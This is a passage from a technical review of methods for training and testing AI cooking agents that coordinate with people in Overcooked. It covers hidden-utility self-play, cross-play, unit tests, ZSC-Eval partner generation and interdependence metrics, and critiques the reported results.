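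$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The total can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero when the partner behaves exactly like the person. Suppose that, in some state, a person goes for a tomato 90% of the time and for an onion 10% of the time. With $\alpha=1$, the hidden rewards for these choices are $\log 0.9\approx-0.11$ and $\log 0.1\approx-2.30$, and a partner who maximises reward plus entropy reproduces the 90:10 split. (An action the person never takes would need a reward of minus infinity, so strictly this formula covers only people who might do anything.)

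The lemma proves less than it seems to. It would be trivial without the entropy bonus, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere would make every policy a best response. The bonus makes the reward pick out one policy, but only because the reward contains a separate number for every action in every state. Such a reward restates the person's behaviour, so nobody could write it down without already knowing that behaviour. A companion theorem states that an agent trained on the right distribution of hidden rewards does almost as well with people as any agent could, but it gives no method for finding that distribution.

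### From the lemma to event weights

HSP's hidden reward is the weighted sum of events described in the first section. On the three onion-only layouts that Yu and colleagues tested, HSP draws each weight at random from a short list.

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Picking up an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
| Picking up a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Taking a soup out of the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
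| Putting an onion in the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| Task reward (multiplier) | 0, 1 |

These lists allow 216 combinations. In half of them, the partner receives no task reward. One such partner might fill pots but avoid the finished soup.

The program draws 36 sets of weights and trains a pair of policies for each, one on the hidden reward and one on the task reward. It keeps the partners with hidden rewards. Many of these behave alike, since different weights can lead to the same best policy, so the program then selects the 18 most varied. It counts how often each event happens in an average game with each partner. If $E_k^{(i)}$ is the count of event $k$ with partner $i$, the distance between partners $i$ and $j$ is

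$$\sum_k \frac{|E_k^{(i)}-E_k^{(j)}|}{\max_n E_k^{(n)}}.$$

Suppose one partner's games have 20 onions in the pot and no deliveries, and another's have 5 onions and 5 deliveries. If the highest counts for any partner are 20 onions and 10 deliveries, the distance between these two is $15/20+5/10=1.25$. The program starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total distance.

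Event counts don't record how a cook moves, so two partners who circle the kitchen in opposite directions but handle the same number of onions and soups have a distance of zero. The other half of the HSP pool can supply variety in movement. It contains 18 policies from MEP, a variant of FCP whose only addition to the game's ordinary reward is a bonus for varied behaviour across the population.

Yu and colleagues conclude that near-duplicates in the pool hurt performance. When they kept all 36 biased partners alongside the 18 from MEP, the score with human clones in Coordination Ring fell from about 160 to 139. But a pool of 36 unfiltered biased partners and no MEP policies also contained duplicates and scored about 158 there, so duplicates can't be the whole explanation.

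### Did the biased partners help?

When paired with Carroll and colleagues' clones of human play, HSP did slightly better than MEP in Asymmetric Advantages and about the same in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The clones had learned from onion-only games, so HSP had little chance to show an advantage.

The differences were larger with scripted partners that had a strong preference. In Distant Tomato, Yu and colleagues paired each agent with a cook that only puts tomatoes in the pot. HSP scored 278 points, and the other three agents scored between 16 and 23. HSP's lead was usually smaller, and sometimes absent, when the scripted partner also delivered soups or when onions were the only ingredient.

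They also recruited 60 volunteers, 12 per layout, most of whom had never played Overcooked. Participants first played freely with four agents and ranked them, then tried to score as many points as they could in 24 games. The table shows average scores from those games for three of the agents. The fourth, trained with another kind of varied pool, was never the best.

| Layout | FCP | MEP | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
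| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 383 |

The fairest comparison is between MEP and HSP. Both used pools of 36 partners, but HSP replaced half of the MEP policies with biased partners. This change added about one soup per game in Counter Circuit and three in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and three recipes. It made no clear difference on the other layouts.

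Neither gain had much to do with disliking an ingredient. In Counter Circuit, the HSP agent passed onions across the counter more often than the other agents did. In Many Orders, it took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, while the others took about 2 or fewer. By this stage the participants were trying to score points, so they had some reason to ignore their tastes. Biased partners may have helped mainly by putting the agent in situations that ordinary partners rarely create.

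HSP scored lowest on Distant Tomato, the layout designed to show its benefit. The differences are small compared with the variation between games (a standard deviation of 60 points or more), so HSP was not necessarily worse. It did respect people's plans more. The HSP agent correctly added 1.4 tomatoes per game to pots that already contained tomatoes, which the other agents never did, and it spoiled about half as many tomato soups. Perhaps people who prefer tomatoes gave up on them when an agent didn't adapt and switched to onions, which earn more points, whereas the HSP agent helped them make tomato soup, which is slower.

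In the free-play stage, participants clearly preferred HSP on every layout except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher.

The designers also gave the agents a lot of help with tomatoes. In Distant Tomato, partners could have a weight of 0, 10 or 20 for picking up a tomato but only −5, 0 or 5 for an onion, so the random draw favoured partners that preferred tomatoes. The final agent also received subgoal rewards: 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot needed one and 5 for placing it well, with a 15-point penalty for putting a tomato in an empty pot. On this layout alone, the subgoal rewards faded to half their value instead of zero. Agents trained with the other methods apparently received the same subgoal rewards and still never added a tomato correctly, so those rewards weren't sufficient by themselves. But the experiment doesn't show whether biased partners would have been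 sufficient without them.

### People who change, and tastes nobody listed

HSP assumes that people don't adapt. A partner in the pool can react to the current state, for example by stepping aside when the agent is in the way, but it doesn't learn from what the agent did earlier. A person might pass onions across the counter for a while, notice that the agent ignores them, and start carrying them instead. No policy in the lemma behaves like this unless the state includes the game's history, and the event weights don't depend on it.

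Because the agent's training partners never change their habits, it has no reason to find out whether a partner would. It may work around a habit that a person would happily drop, and deliver fewer soups as a result. Carroll and colleagues' participants did change their habits, learning to get out of the self-play agent's way.

The list of events also limits what preferences the rewards can express. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who knows the game has to write the list. For the two-ingredient kitchens, they added events such as a placement that makes a soup worthless. No event on the list captures a preference for a direction of travel or for keeping one's distance. A fixed weight also can't express a preference for doing whichever job the partner isn't doing, because the value of filling a pot then depends on what the partner does. Many participants in *Controllable Complementarity*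 chose a clear division of labour, so this kind of preference may be common.

A longer list makes the search harder. In Distant Tomato, the 11 weights have 34,992 possible combinations, of which the program tries 36.

### Partners who agree on the goal but not on the steps

Biased partners in HSP may get no reward for soup. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (April 2026) considers a milder difference, in which all partners share the task reward but their designers chose different subgoal rewards. The subgoal rewards have six weights. Three are for the closeness rewards described earlier, and the others are for putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup. No weight can be negative, so no partner is penalized for doing any of this work.

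The researchers choose ten sets of weights. For each set, they train a small population and a best response to it using TrajeDi, a method that rewards the population's members for behaving differently from one another. They then combine the ten best-response agents into an ensemble. At every timestep, each agent chooses an action, and the ensemble takes the most common choice.

They compare four ways of choosing the weights. The first draws them all at random. The second, stratified sampling, divides the range of each weight into ten equal parts and uses each part once, which keeps the draws from bunching together. The other two use the results of 41 earlier weightings. In one, a small neural network learns to predict the score from the weights, and in the other, a language model proposes ten promising and varied sets of weights.

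The test partners were agents trained with ordinary MAPPO and randomly chosen weights. The table shows the average task reward on three layouts. In Random3 the cooks share one space, while the other two layouts strongly encourage or force them to cooperate.

| Agent | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single TrajeDi agent (baseline) | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Single HSP agent | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
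| Ensemble of ten, same weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of ten, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ensemble of ten, stratified weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ensemble of ten, chosen by language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ensemble of ten, chosen by neural network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

Much of the improvement comes from voting. In Random3, the ensemble with identical weights scores more than three times as much as the single baseline agent. Varying the weights at random adds 18 points, and stratified sampling adds 64. Only the comparisons between ensembles measure the effect of varied rewards. In these, ensembles with varied rewards score higher on all three layouts, by 27% to 119%.

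The researchers tested HSP as a single agent, so its low scores are not evidence against it. The fair comparison is with the single baseline agent, which scored about the same.

The advantage of stratified over random sampling is also less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers appear to have trained only one ensemble per method and layout, so some of the advantage could come from a lucky set of ten weightings. The published weights also don't quite fit the description of stratified sampling. Taking one value from each tenth of the range from 0 to 10 must give an average between 4.5 and 5.5, but the reported average for the potting weight is 3.5.

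The test partners were all trained programs, not people, and their reward weights came from the same range as the ensemble's, so the results apply more to agents from different developers than to a person who dislikes onions. The study also did not compare the ensemble with a single agent trained as the best response to partners from all ten weightings, which would have separated the effect of varied partners from the effect of voting.

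### Filling in the gaps between partners

A designer can also generate new partners from those already in the pool, without training more partners on new rewards. GAMMA, the method introduced in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers $z$, which represents the player's style. The other predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Once trained, the second network can act as a partner for any value of $z$, including values between those of the recorded players. In each training episode, the agent plays with a partner generated from a newly drawn $z$.

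They tested it with 80 people on Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a more complex version with onions and tomatoes. On the more complex layout, people scored 64 points with an agent trained directly on an MEP pool and 88 with one trained on partners generated from the same pool. Both agents depend on the same original partners, so this is a like-for-like test of the generative model.

The best agent in the study used both simulated partners and recordings of people. It beat the strongest existing method by 60% on Counter Circuit and 43% on the complex layout, but the comparison is uneven because each competing method used only one of these two sources.

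Generated partners can't make up for a style that the pool lacks altogether. The pool from a method called CoMeDi contained no cooks that used tomatoes. Agents trained on it did badly with people on the complex layout, and although GAMMA improved the score, its agent never learned to use tomatoes either. Liang and colleagues describe the problem as "garbage in, garbage out". HSP could supply the missing tomato cooks, and GAMMA could then fill in the styles between theirs and those of the other cooks.

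### Many kitchens instead of many partners

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) returns to plain self-play but changes the kitchen in every episode. A generator places pots, ingredients, dishes and serving counters at random and ensures that the cooks can still make soup. An agent can't rely on a routine such as always using the top pot, because the next kitchen may have no top pot. Other-play has a similar effect in Hanabi by relabelling the colours.

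In a simple game, two players on a grid earn points when they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents trained on one fixed grid learned a convention for who goes to which square, and failed with partners that had learned the opposite one. Agents trained with the squares and starting positions shuffled coordinated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, even on the fixed grid, which they had never seen.

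In the user study, 80 people played Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, 40 on each. They scored significantly higher with the agent trained on many kitchens than with an FCP agent ($p<0.001$), even though the setup favored the FCP agent. All the methods trained for three billion timesteps, but the FCP agent did all its training on the test layout, which the many-kitchen agent had never seen.

The many-kitchen agent scored lower than E3T, an agent that trains on a single layout with a partly random partner and learns to predict that partner's actions. Yet people rated the many-kitchen agent as more adaptive and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues suggest that making way for people can lower the score if they are playing badly. After training for another 100 million timesteps on the test layout, the many-kitchen agent received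 significantly higher ratings than E3T, although it still scored lower.

This training doesn't address the tomato problem, because both cooks still pursue the same reward in every kitchen. If onion soup earned more reward in all of them, the agent would again have little practice with a partner who prefers tomatoes. State blocking, the method of Kang and colleagues, has the same limit because it varies the states available to the agents in training but not the goal.

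### Adapting during the game

The agents in FCP and HSP already adapt within an episode, since they use their memory of the partner's recent actions to choose their own. TALENTS uses online adaptation, which makes this a separate step where the agent updates its estimate of the partner's strategy as they play. In principle, this suits people who change their minds, whom HSP's frozen partners don't represent.

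Recognising a partner's strategy is only useful if the agent has a good response to it. An agent might work out within a few seconds that its partner wants tomato soup, but if it has only practised making onion soup, it won't know how to help.

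## How can an agent be tested without any human data?

A designer without recordings of people can still test an agent with trained or scripted partners. Cross-play is the natural first test because it needs only a few more training runs of the same method. Testing particular situations or generating partners specially for the test takes more work. Once an agent can make soup with an unfamiliar partner, it is also worth measuring which tasks each cook does and how much each uses the other's work.

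### Cross-play between training runs

Suppose a designer trains three agents that differ only in their random seed, then pairs each one with itself and with the other two. The scores here are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 60 | 90 |
| Agent B | 60 | 190 | 150 |
| Agent C | 90 | 150 | 180 |

The agents average 190 points with themselves and 100 across the three mixed pairs, so the gap is 90 points. In a kitchen where the two cooks start in different places, each pair has to play both ways round. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* defines the score of a pair as

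$$J_{XP}(A,B)=\tfrac12\big[J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)\big],$$

where $A_1$ is agent A in the first cook's position and $B_2$ is agent B in the second's. If A and B score 80 one way round and 40 the other, their entry in the table is 60.

The separate entries are more informative than the gap. Agent A scores highest with itself but averages only 75 with the others, while C scores lowest with itself and averages 120. A designer who chose the agent with the best self-play score would get the worst partner. B and C do fairly well together, which suggests that they learned similar strategies and A learned a different one.

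*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with ten PPO agents on each of the original layouts, then repeated it with agents trained from a wider range of starting states.

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
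| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

With ordinary training, the gap is negligible on two layouts and large on the other three, but it also depends a good deal on the details of training. In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents scored almost the same as these agents when paired with themselves, but only 10 points in cross-play. Designers therefore have to measure the gap for their own agents instead of looking it up by layout.

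### What a large gap and a small gap can hide

The cause of a large gap isn't clear from the gap alone. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which turns on a numbered light bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses, so the second player, Bob, could always work out the animal. But a Bob trained in self-play has seen only the bulbs that its own Alice turns on, and it guesses badly when another Alice turns on a different one. The two agents seem to have incompatible codes, although the odd-even rule would work with every partner. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

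The varied starts in the table are a similar remedy for Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues repeatedly let every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth state, and began later self-play episodes from the saved states. No agent trained with another, but each practised in situations that other agents had created. The gap almost disappeared in Forced Coordination and shrank a good deal in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The researchers conclude that most of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states, not from conflicting conventions, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination. A wide range of training states isn't enough in their new version of the game, which hides information from the cooks so that they have to communicate.

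This conclusion is most convincing for Forced Coordination, because in the other two layouts the agents still lose about a quarter of their score when they play with each other. The saved states may also have spread conventions between training runs, because an agent that starts in the middle of another pair's game, with onions already on a certain counter, gets some practice with that pair's way of working.

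A small gap can be just as misleading, because the agents may all share one convention. Suppose every agent learned to use only the top pot in Asymmetric Advantages, as Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent did. Each would score about as well with the others as with itself, so the gap would be close to zero. But the agents would still have trouble working with people, who use both pots.

Agents that learn from the same reward by the same method can easily develop the same habits. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that populations trained with MEP behaved alike even when they differed in random seed, training settings and network design.

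Even in Cramped Room, where the gap is only two points, people can easily confuse trained agents. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents Carroll and colleagues had put online. When a person left dishes on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. These weren't the agents in the table, but cross-play wouldn't expose such a weakness in any agent unless its partners also left dishes on counters.

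### Cross-play between event weights

Cross-play can also measure whether subgoal rewards affect which agents can work together. The designer trains several agents with each of two sets of event weights, then compares pairs trained with the same weights to pairs trained with different ones.

In a hypothetical example, agents average 190 points with themselves, 120 with agents that differ only in their seed, and 70 with agents that also have different weights. Changing the seed therefore lowers the average by 70 points, and also changing the weights lowers it by another 50. If the last two averages were equal, the weights would have no measurable effect on compatibility.

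The scores should include only the task reward, because subgoal points can reverse a ranking. In one kitchen in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, the ensemble whose weights a language model chose had the highest score, 146, when subgoal points were included. On task reward alone, it scored 47, slightly less than the ensemble with random weights.

A good result across weights has much the same limit as a good result across seeds. All the partners learned by the same algorithm from the same list of events, so they may all lack some habit common among people.

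### Unit tests for particular situations

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) adapted unit tests from software engineering to check how agents handle human behaviour, such as stopping to think, leaving things on counters and insisting on finishing jobs that somebody else is better placed to do. A programmer writes a unit test by choosing an input that might cause trouble and specifying the correct output. For a cooking agent, the input is a kitchen situation and a partner with a certain behaviour, and the correct output is what the agent should do within a time limit.

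| What the test checks | Situation | What the agent must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual states | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Unusual states | An onion or dish that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| Unusual states | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| Unusual states | The agent is in an unlikely place, or the counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Carry on as normal |
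| Unusual partners | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Unusual partners | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
| Unusual partners | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| Memory of the partner | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Memory of the partner | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

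The last two situations test memory because an agent can't tell from one timestep whether its partner has left the keyboard or briefly paused.

Knott and colleagues turned each situation into several tests with slightly different starting positions, because details that shouldn't matter can change what a neural network does. An agent's score is the proportion of 50 attempts in which it passes. They wrote tests for four new layouts and ran them on agents that had trained with various models of people. No agent scored above 65%.

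The tests aren't unreasonably hard. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the tests with unusual states, 95% on those with unusual partners and 75% on the memory tests. The program had almost no memory, though, so an agent can apparently pass many of the memory tests without remembering much about its partner.

The researchers also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners, and the results sometimes differed from those of the unit tests. When agents began their training episodes from states in recorded human games, they generally passed more unit tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. That experiment used human data for training, but a designer can write and run the tests without any.

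The search for hard cases is difficult to automate, because a program that looked for the partner with whom the agent does worst could return one that stands in front of the serving counter all game. Somebody has to decide which difficulties are reasonable, and Knott and colleagues chose situations in which the right action would be obvious to a person.

Knott and colleagues discarded situations with more than one right answer. In one test, the partner already holds a dish, so the agent should fetch an onion. If the partner held nothing, the agent could sensibly fetch either a dish or an onion, depending on how the partner likes to play. Cooks need a convention precisely when several actions are reasonable, so the tests leave out the situations in which conventions matter most. They suggest that future tests could accept any reasonable action. Such a test would catch an agent that does something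 senseless, but not one that makes a sensible choice its partner doesn't expect.

The tests cover only the cases the designer thought of, so an agent with a perfect score may still fail in others. They are still useful for finding specific faults, and the designer can add a test whenever an agent fails in an unforeseen way.

### Test partners made from event rewards

ZSC-Eval is a set of programs that generates test partners automatically. It trains them much as Hidden-Utility Self-Play trains its biased partners, using the game's own reward plus a weighted sum of events. At most three of the weights can be nonzero, and each must be between -20 and 20. Every partner keeps at least a tenth of the game reward, so that it has some reason to help.

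Suppose a partner receives the full game reward and has a weight of −20 for delivering a soup itself. It gains $20-20=0$ points when it delivers a soup and 20 when the agent delivers one, so it has a reason to cook and leave the serving to the agent.

As in HSP, each candidate trains with a second agent that learns from the ordinary game reward. ZSC-Eval also keeps the second agent as an approximate best response to the candidate. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidates and excluded any that couldn't deliver a soup even with this partner.

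They then chose partners whose best responses differ, since different partners don't always require different skills. One partner may stand in a corner while another wanders about, but the agent has to make soup alone with either of them. For each best response $i$, the program counts how often each event happens in an average game and stores the counts as a list $\theta_i$. The diversity of a set of partners $S$ is the determinant of a matrix that compares these lists:

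$$\text{BR-Div}(S)=\det K_S,\qquad K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j.$$

In an invented example, two best responses are described only by how many onions they pot and how many soups they deliver. If the counts are $(15,0)$ and $(12,1)$, the determinant is $225\times145-180^2=225$. If they are $(15,0)$ and $(0,5)$, it is $225\times25-0^2=5625$, which is larger because the two agents do different jobs. If one agent's counts are a multiple of the other's, the determinant is zero.

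The program repeatedly draws sets of partners, favouring sets with large determinants, and keeps the most diverse one. It also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners. The final set has 20 or 30 partners, depending on the layout.

Like HSP's selection, this one ignores the routes cooks take. The determinant is also zero for any set with more partners than kinds of event, so the program can't usefully compare larger sets this way.

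### Scoring an agent against the best response

A raw average would give most influence to partners with whom high scores are possible. ZSC-Eval instead divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi)=\operatorname*{Aggr}_{i\in S}\frac{J(\pi,\pi_{w^i})}{J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_{w^i}),\pi_{w^i})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent under test, $\pi_{w^i}$ is partner $i$, $\widehat{BR}$ is the approximate best response and Aggr is a type of average. If an agent scores 150 out of a possible 200 with a skilled partner and 10 out of 40 with a weak one, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.5. Dividing the total score by the total possible score would give 0.67 and partly hide the failure with the weak partner.

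A ratio near 1 means the tested agent does almost as well as an agent trained for that partner. But if this best-response agent is poorly trained, the denominator is too low and the ratio overstates how well the tested agent does.

The choice of average can also hide failures. Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the ratios. This makes the result less sensitive to chance, but an agent could get nothing with five of 20 partners and still keep its score. The researchers also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, which leaves out the same failures. The designer of an agent that will work with people should look at the lowest ratios as well.

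In a simulated football game with three players on the agents' team, plain self-play scored 0.20. FCP, MEP, HSP and two other methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, too close to rank with confidence. In Overcooked, agents had lower ratios with skilled partners than with moderate ones. Wang and colleagues suggest the usual training pools contain too few kinds of skilled partner.

HSP came first in 48% of the Overcooked rankings, more often than any other method. This could partly be because HSP's practice partners and ZSC-Eval's test partners are trained with similar event rewards. Wang and colleagues criticise cross-play because it tests agents with partners like those they trained with, and their own test may favour HSP for the same reason.

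ZSC-Eval also compared its rankings with results from 145 people on two layouts. Among five methods, the generated partners produced the same order as people in Counter Circuit and swapped second and third place in Coordination Ring. Clones of human play matched the human ranking equally well in Coordination Ring, but in Counter Circuit they ranked the method that did best with people third. These results are encouraging for ZSC-Eval, but the sample is small, and plain self-play came last with every type of partner.

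### Who does which job?

An agent can score well with all these partners while dividing the work in a way that people would find strange. Event counts can reveal this too. ZSC-Eval uses them to compare trained agents with one another, but a designer can also compare the counts with a task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and shows who can reach what, how far they must walk and where they have to wait.

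In Asymmetric Advantages, the left cook is better placed to deliver, so a designer would expect people to specialise. People would probably also use both pots, since one soup can cook while they fill the other pot. The designer writes down a range for each expectation and checks whether the agent's games fall within it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Expected with people | Two copies of the agent |
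|---|---|---|
| Left cook's share of onions potted | 10–30% | 45% |
| Left cook's share of soups delivered | 80–100% | 55% |
| Share of soups from the bottom pot | 35–65% | 5% |

All three results are outside the expected range. The agents share the work fairly equally, but each cook seems to make whole soups alone, and both rely on the top pot. A person standing near the serving counter might wait a long time for the agent to fill the pots. A designer who kept separate counts for the two pots would have found the habit that caused trouble for Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent.

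An agent's share of the work also depends on its partner, so testing it with a copy of itself isn't enough. The designer can add a scripted cook that only pots onions and another that only delivers. If the agent pots half the onions with both, it probably isn't adapting to its partner. If it delivers more with the cook that pots and pots more with the cook that delivers, it is at least doing the work its partner leaves undone.

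It is best to write down the expected ranges before looking at the agent's counts, because it is easy to rationalize the agent's habits afterwards. Even then, the task analysis is a guess about people. An analysis of walking distances, for example, predicts what would be efficient, which isn't always what people prefer. The counts also omit order, timing and routes, so two cooks can divide the jobs as expected and still block each other in the corridors.

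### Does each cook use the other's work?

A cook's share of the work doesn't show whether the partner made any use of it. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure this with interdependence, the degree to which each partner's actions make use of what the other has done. They describe the game in STRIPS, a notation for planning problems. In STRIPS, an action $a$ has a set of preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which must be true before it can happen, and a set of facts that it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different agents, $a_j$ at time $t$ and $a_i$ at $k$ timesteps later, such that

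$$\text{add}(a_j^{t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}).$$

If cook $j$ puts an onion on the counter, one effect is that the counter has an onion on it. Cook $i$ can pick up an onion there only if this is true, so the two actions form an interdependence. Taken literally, the formula requires the second action to depend on every effect of the first, which could include cook $j$'s hands now being empty. The software in an extended version of the paper (2025) checks only whether at least one precondition of the second action matches an effect of the first.

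An interdependence is constructive if it meets two conditions:

- The object contributes to the goal. In Overcooked, the onion has to end up in a soup that the team delivers.
- The object doesn't go round in a loop. The cook who gave it away must not get it back in the same state, and the cook who received it must not have held it in that state before.

The second condition excludes the endless handovers caused by a bonus in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, but it can also exclude useful ones. In the extended version's example, a nurse hands a medical kit to a colleague, takes it back and uses it to treat a patient. To count this handover, the designer has to anticipate the case and record that the kit changed hands temporarily.

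### High scores with little cooperation

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents in Forced Coordination, where the cooks must pass everything across a counter, and Counter Circuit, where passing is optional. The agents came from FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, a method that keeps adding partners to its training pool. They recruited 36 students, most of whom had never played the game, including five for a pilot study.

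This table shows the averages with people. The number of constructive interdependencies per soup follows from the other figures, at 20 points per soup.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Per soup | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 |
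| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 |

In Counter Circuit, the team with COLE made nearly four soups per game but completed fewer than two useful handovers. A team that passed every onion across the counter would complete at least three handovers per soup. The correlation between score and constructive interdependencies was 0.19, so a high score there is little evidence of cooperation.

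In Forced Coordination, the correlation was 0.81. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the task reward is a reliable sign of cooperation where the task requires it. That is true, but the layout largely guarantees it, because each soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, which makes four handovers. Every agent averaged almost exactly four per soup, so on this layout the metric adds very little to a count of soups.

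Tests with learned models of people in place of participants also produced high scores with little cooperation in Counter Circuit. HSP scored highest, with 160 points and 4.5 constructive interdependencies, while MEP scored 140 with only about one. When the agents played with copies of themselves, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP had 1.8.

A scripted partner made the failures easier to see. It always put onions on the central counter in Counter Circuit so that the agents could pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. The agents ignored most of the onions.

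| Agent | Score with the scripted partner | Scripted partner's offers ignored | People's offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36.0 | 89% | 70% |
| MEP | 43.3 | 76% | 82% |
| HSP | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| FCP | 0 | 100% | 98% |

This is surprising for HSP, because Yu and colleagues had found that their HSP agent passed onions across the counter more often than other agents did. But an agent may learn to pass onions without learning to pick up its partner's.

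Biswas and colleagues also estimated how many constructive interdependencies each team would have had if both cooks had followed the cooperative plan. The estimates were 4.4 for COLE and 6.6 for MEP, far above the 0.6 and 0.8 they achieved. The estimate was zero for HSP and FCP, which delivered nothing. The estimate therefore seems to depend on how many soups each team actually made, and it probably understates what a fully cooperative pair could do.

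The figures for ignored offers probably overstate how uncooperative the agents were with people. An object put on the counter counts as an offer, because the partner could pick it up. But people also put things down to free their hands or because they picked up the wrong object. Even in Forced Coordination, the agents left 37% to 41% of people's offers on the counter.

The metric also misses help in which no object changes hands. A cook who steps aside in a corridor, or leaves the last onion to a partner who is closer, creates no interdependence by this definition. A low count isn't always a fault, since some people may prefer to make soup on their own. The designer should compare the count with how much the layout rewards handing objects over, and treat ignored offers as a more direct sign of trouble.

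Biswas and colleagues also used the metric as a subgoal reward. They added 0.3 points per constructive interdependence to the task reward and trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for five million timesteps. The agents handed over useful objects more often, but their task reward stayed about the same. The researchers did not report testing these agents with people. Rewarding interdependence also makes a high count weaker evidence of good cooperation, because the agents may have learned to raise the count without cooperating better.

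### Many partners are not the same as people

An agent that passes all these tests can work with agents from other training runs, cope with a partner who stands still, and pick up an onion that a partner leaves on the counter. Its performance with people will depend on how they play, which none of the tests measures.

Suppose an agent achieves 90% of the best possible score with 19 of 20 test partners and 20% with the last one, who prefers to fill the bottom pot. It averages 86.5% across the set. If 70% of people play like the last partner and the rest like the others, the agent will average only $0.3\times90+0.7\times20=41\%$ with people. A more varied set of partners makes it more likely that at least one of them plays like a person, but the designer still won't know which one that is or how much weight to give its score.

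An agent can also fail these tests and still work well with people. For example, it may have trouble with a partner who refuses to touch dishes, but few people cook like that. To predict which failures will matter, the designer needs evidence or a theory about what people are likely to do.

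## Can a model of human reasoning stand in for people?

A designer who has no recordings of people in a particular kitchen still knows that people in general make mistakes, often choose the quickest job, and pick options that stand out. A stand-in can bring this knowledge to a new task, either through a psychological theory built into a planning program or through a language model. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so "without human data" here means only that nobody recorded people doing this task.

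### Planners that make mistakes

Carroll and colleagues' joint planner did badly with the human proxy partly because it expected perfect play. A common remedy is to assume that the partner errs, but makes costly errors less often than cheap ones. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward of action $a$ in state $s$, the partner chooses $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

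The number $\beta$ sets how close the partner comes to perfect play. Suppose fetching a dish is worth 10 points, fetching an onion 9 and waiting 5. At $\beta=1$, the partner fetches the dish 73% of the time and the onion 27%, and almost never waits. At $\beta=0.1$, the figures are 40%, 36% and 24%. At $\beta=0$, the partner acts at random.

Without human data, the designer has to guess $\beta$. The formula also makes each error independent of earlier ones, whereas a person who has overlooked the bottom pot will probably keep overlooking it.

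### Inferring what a partner is doing

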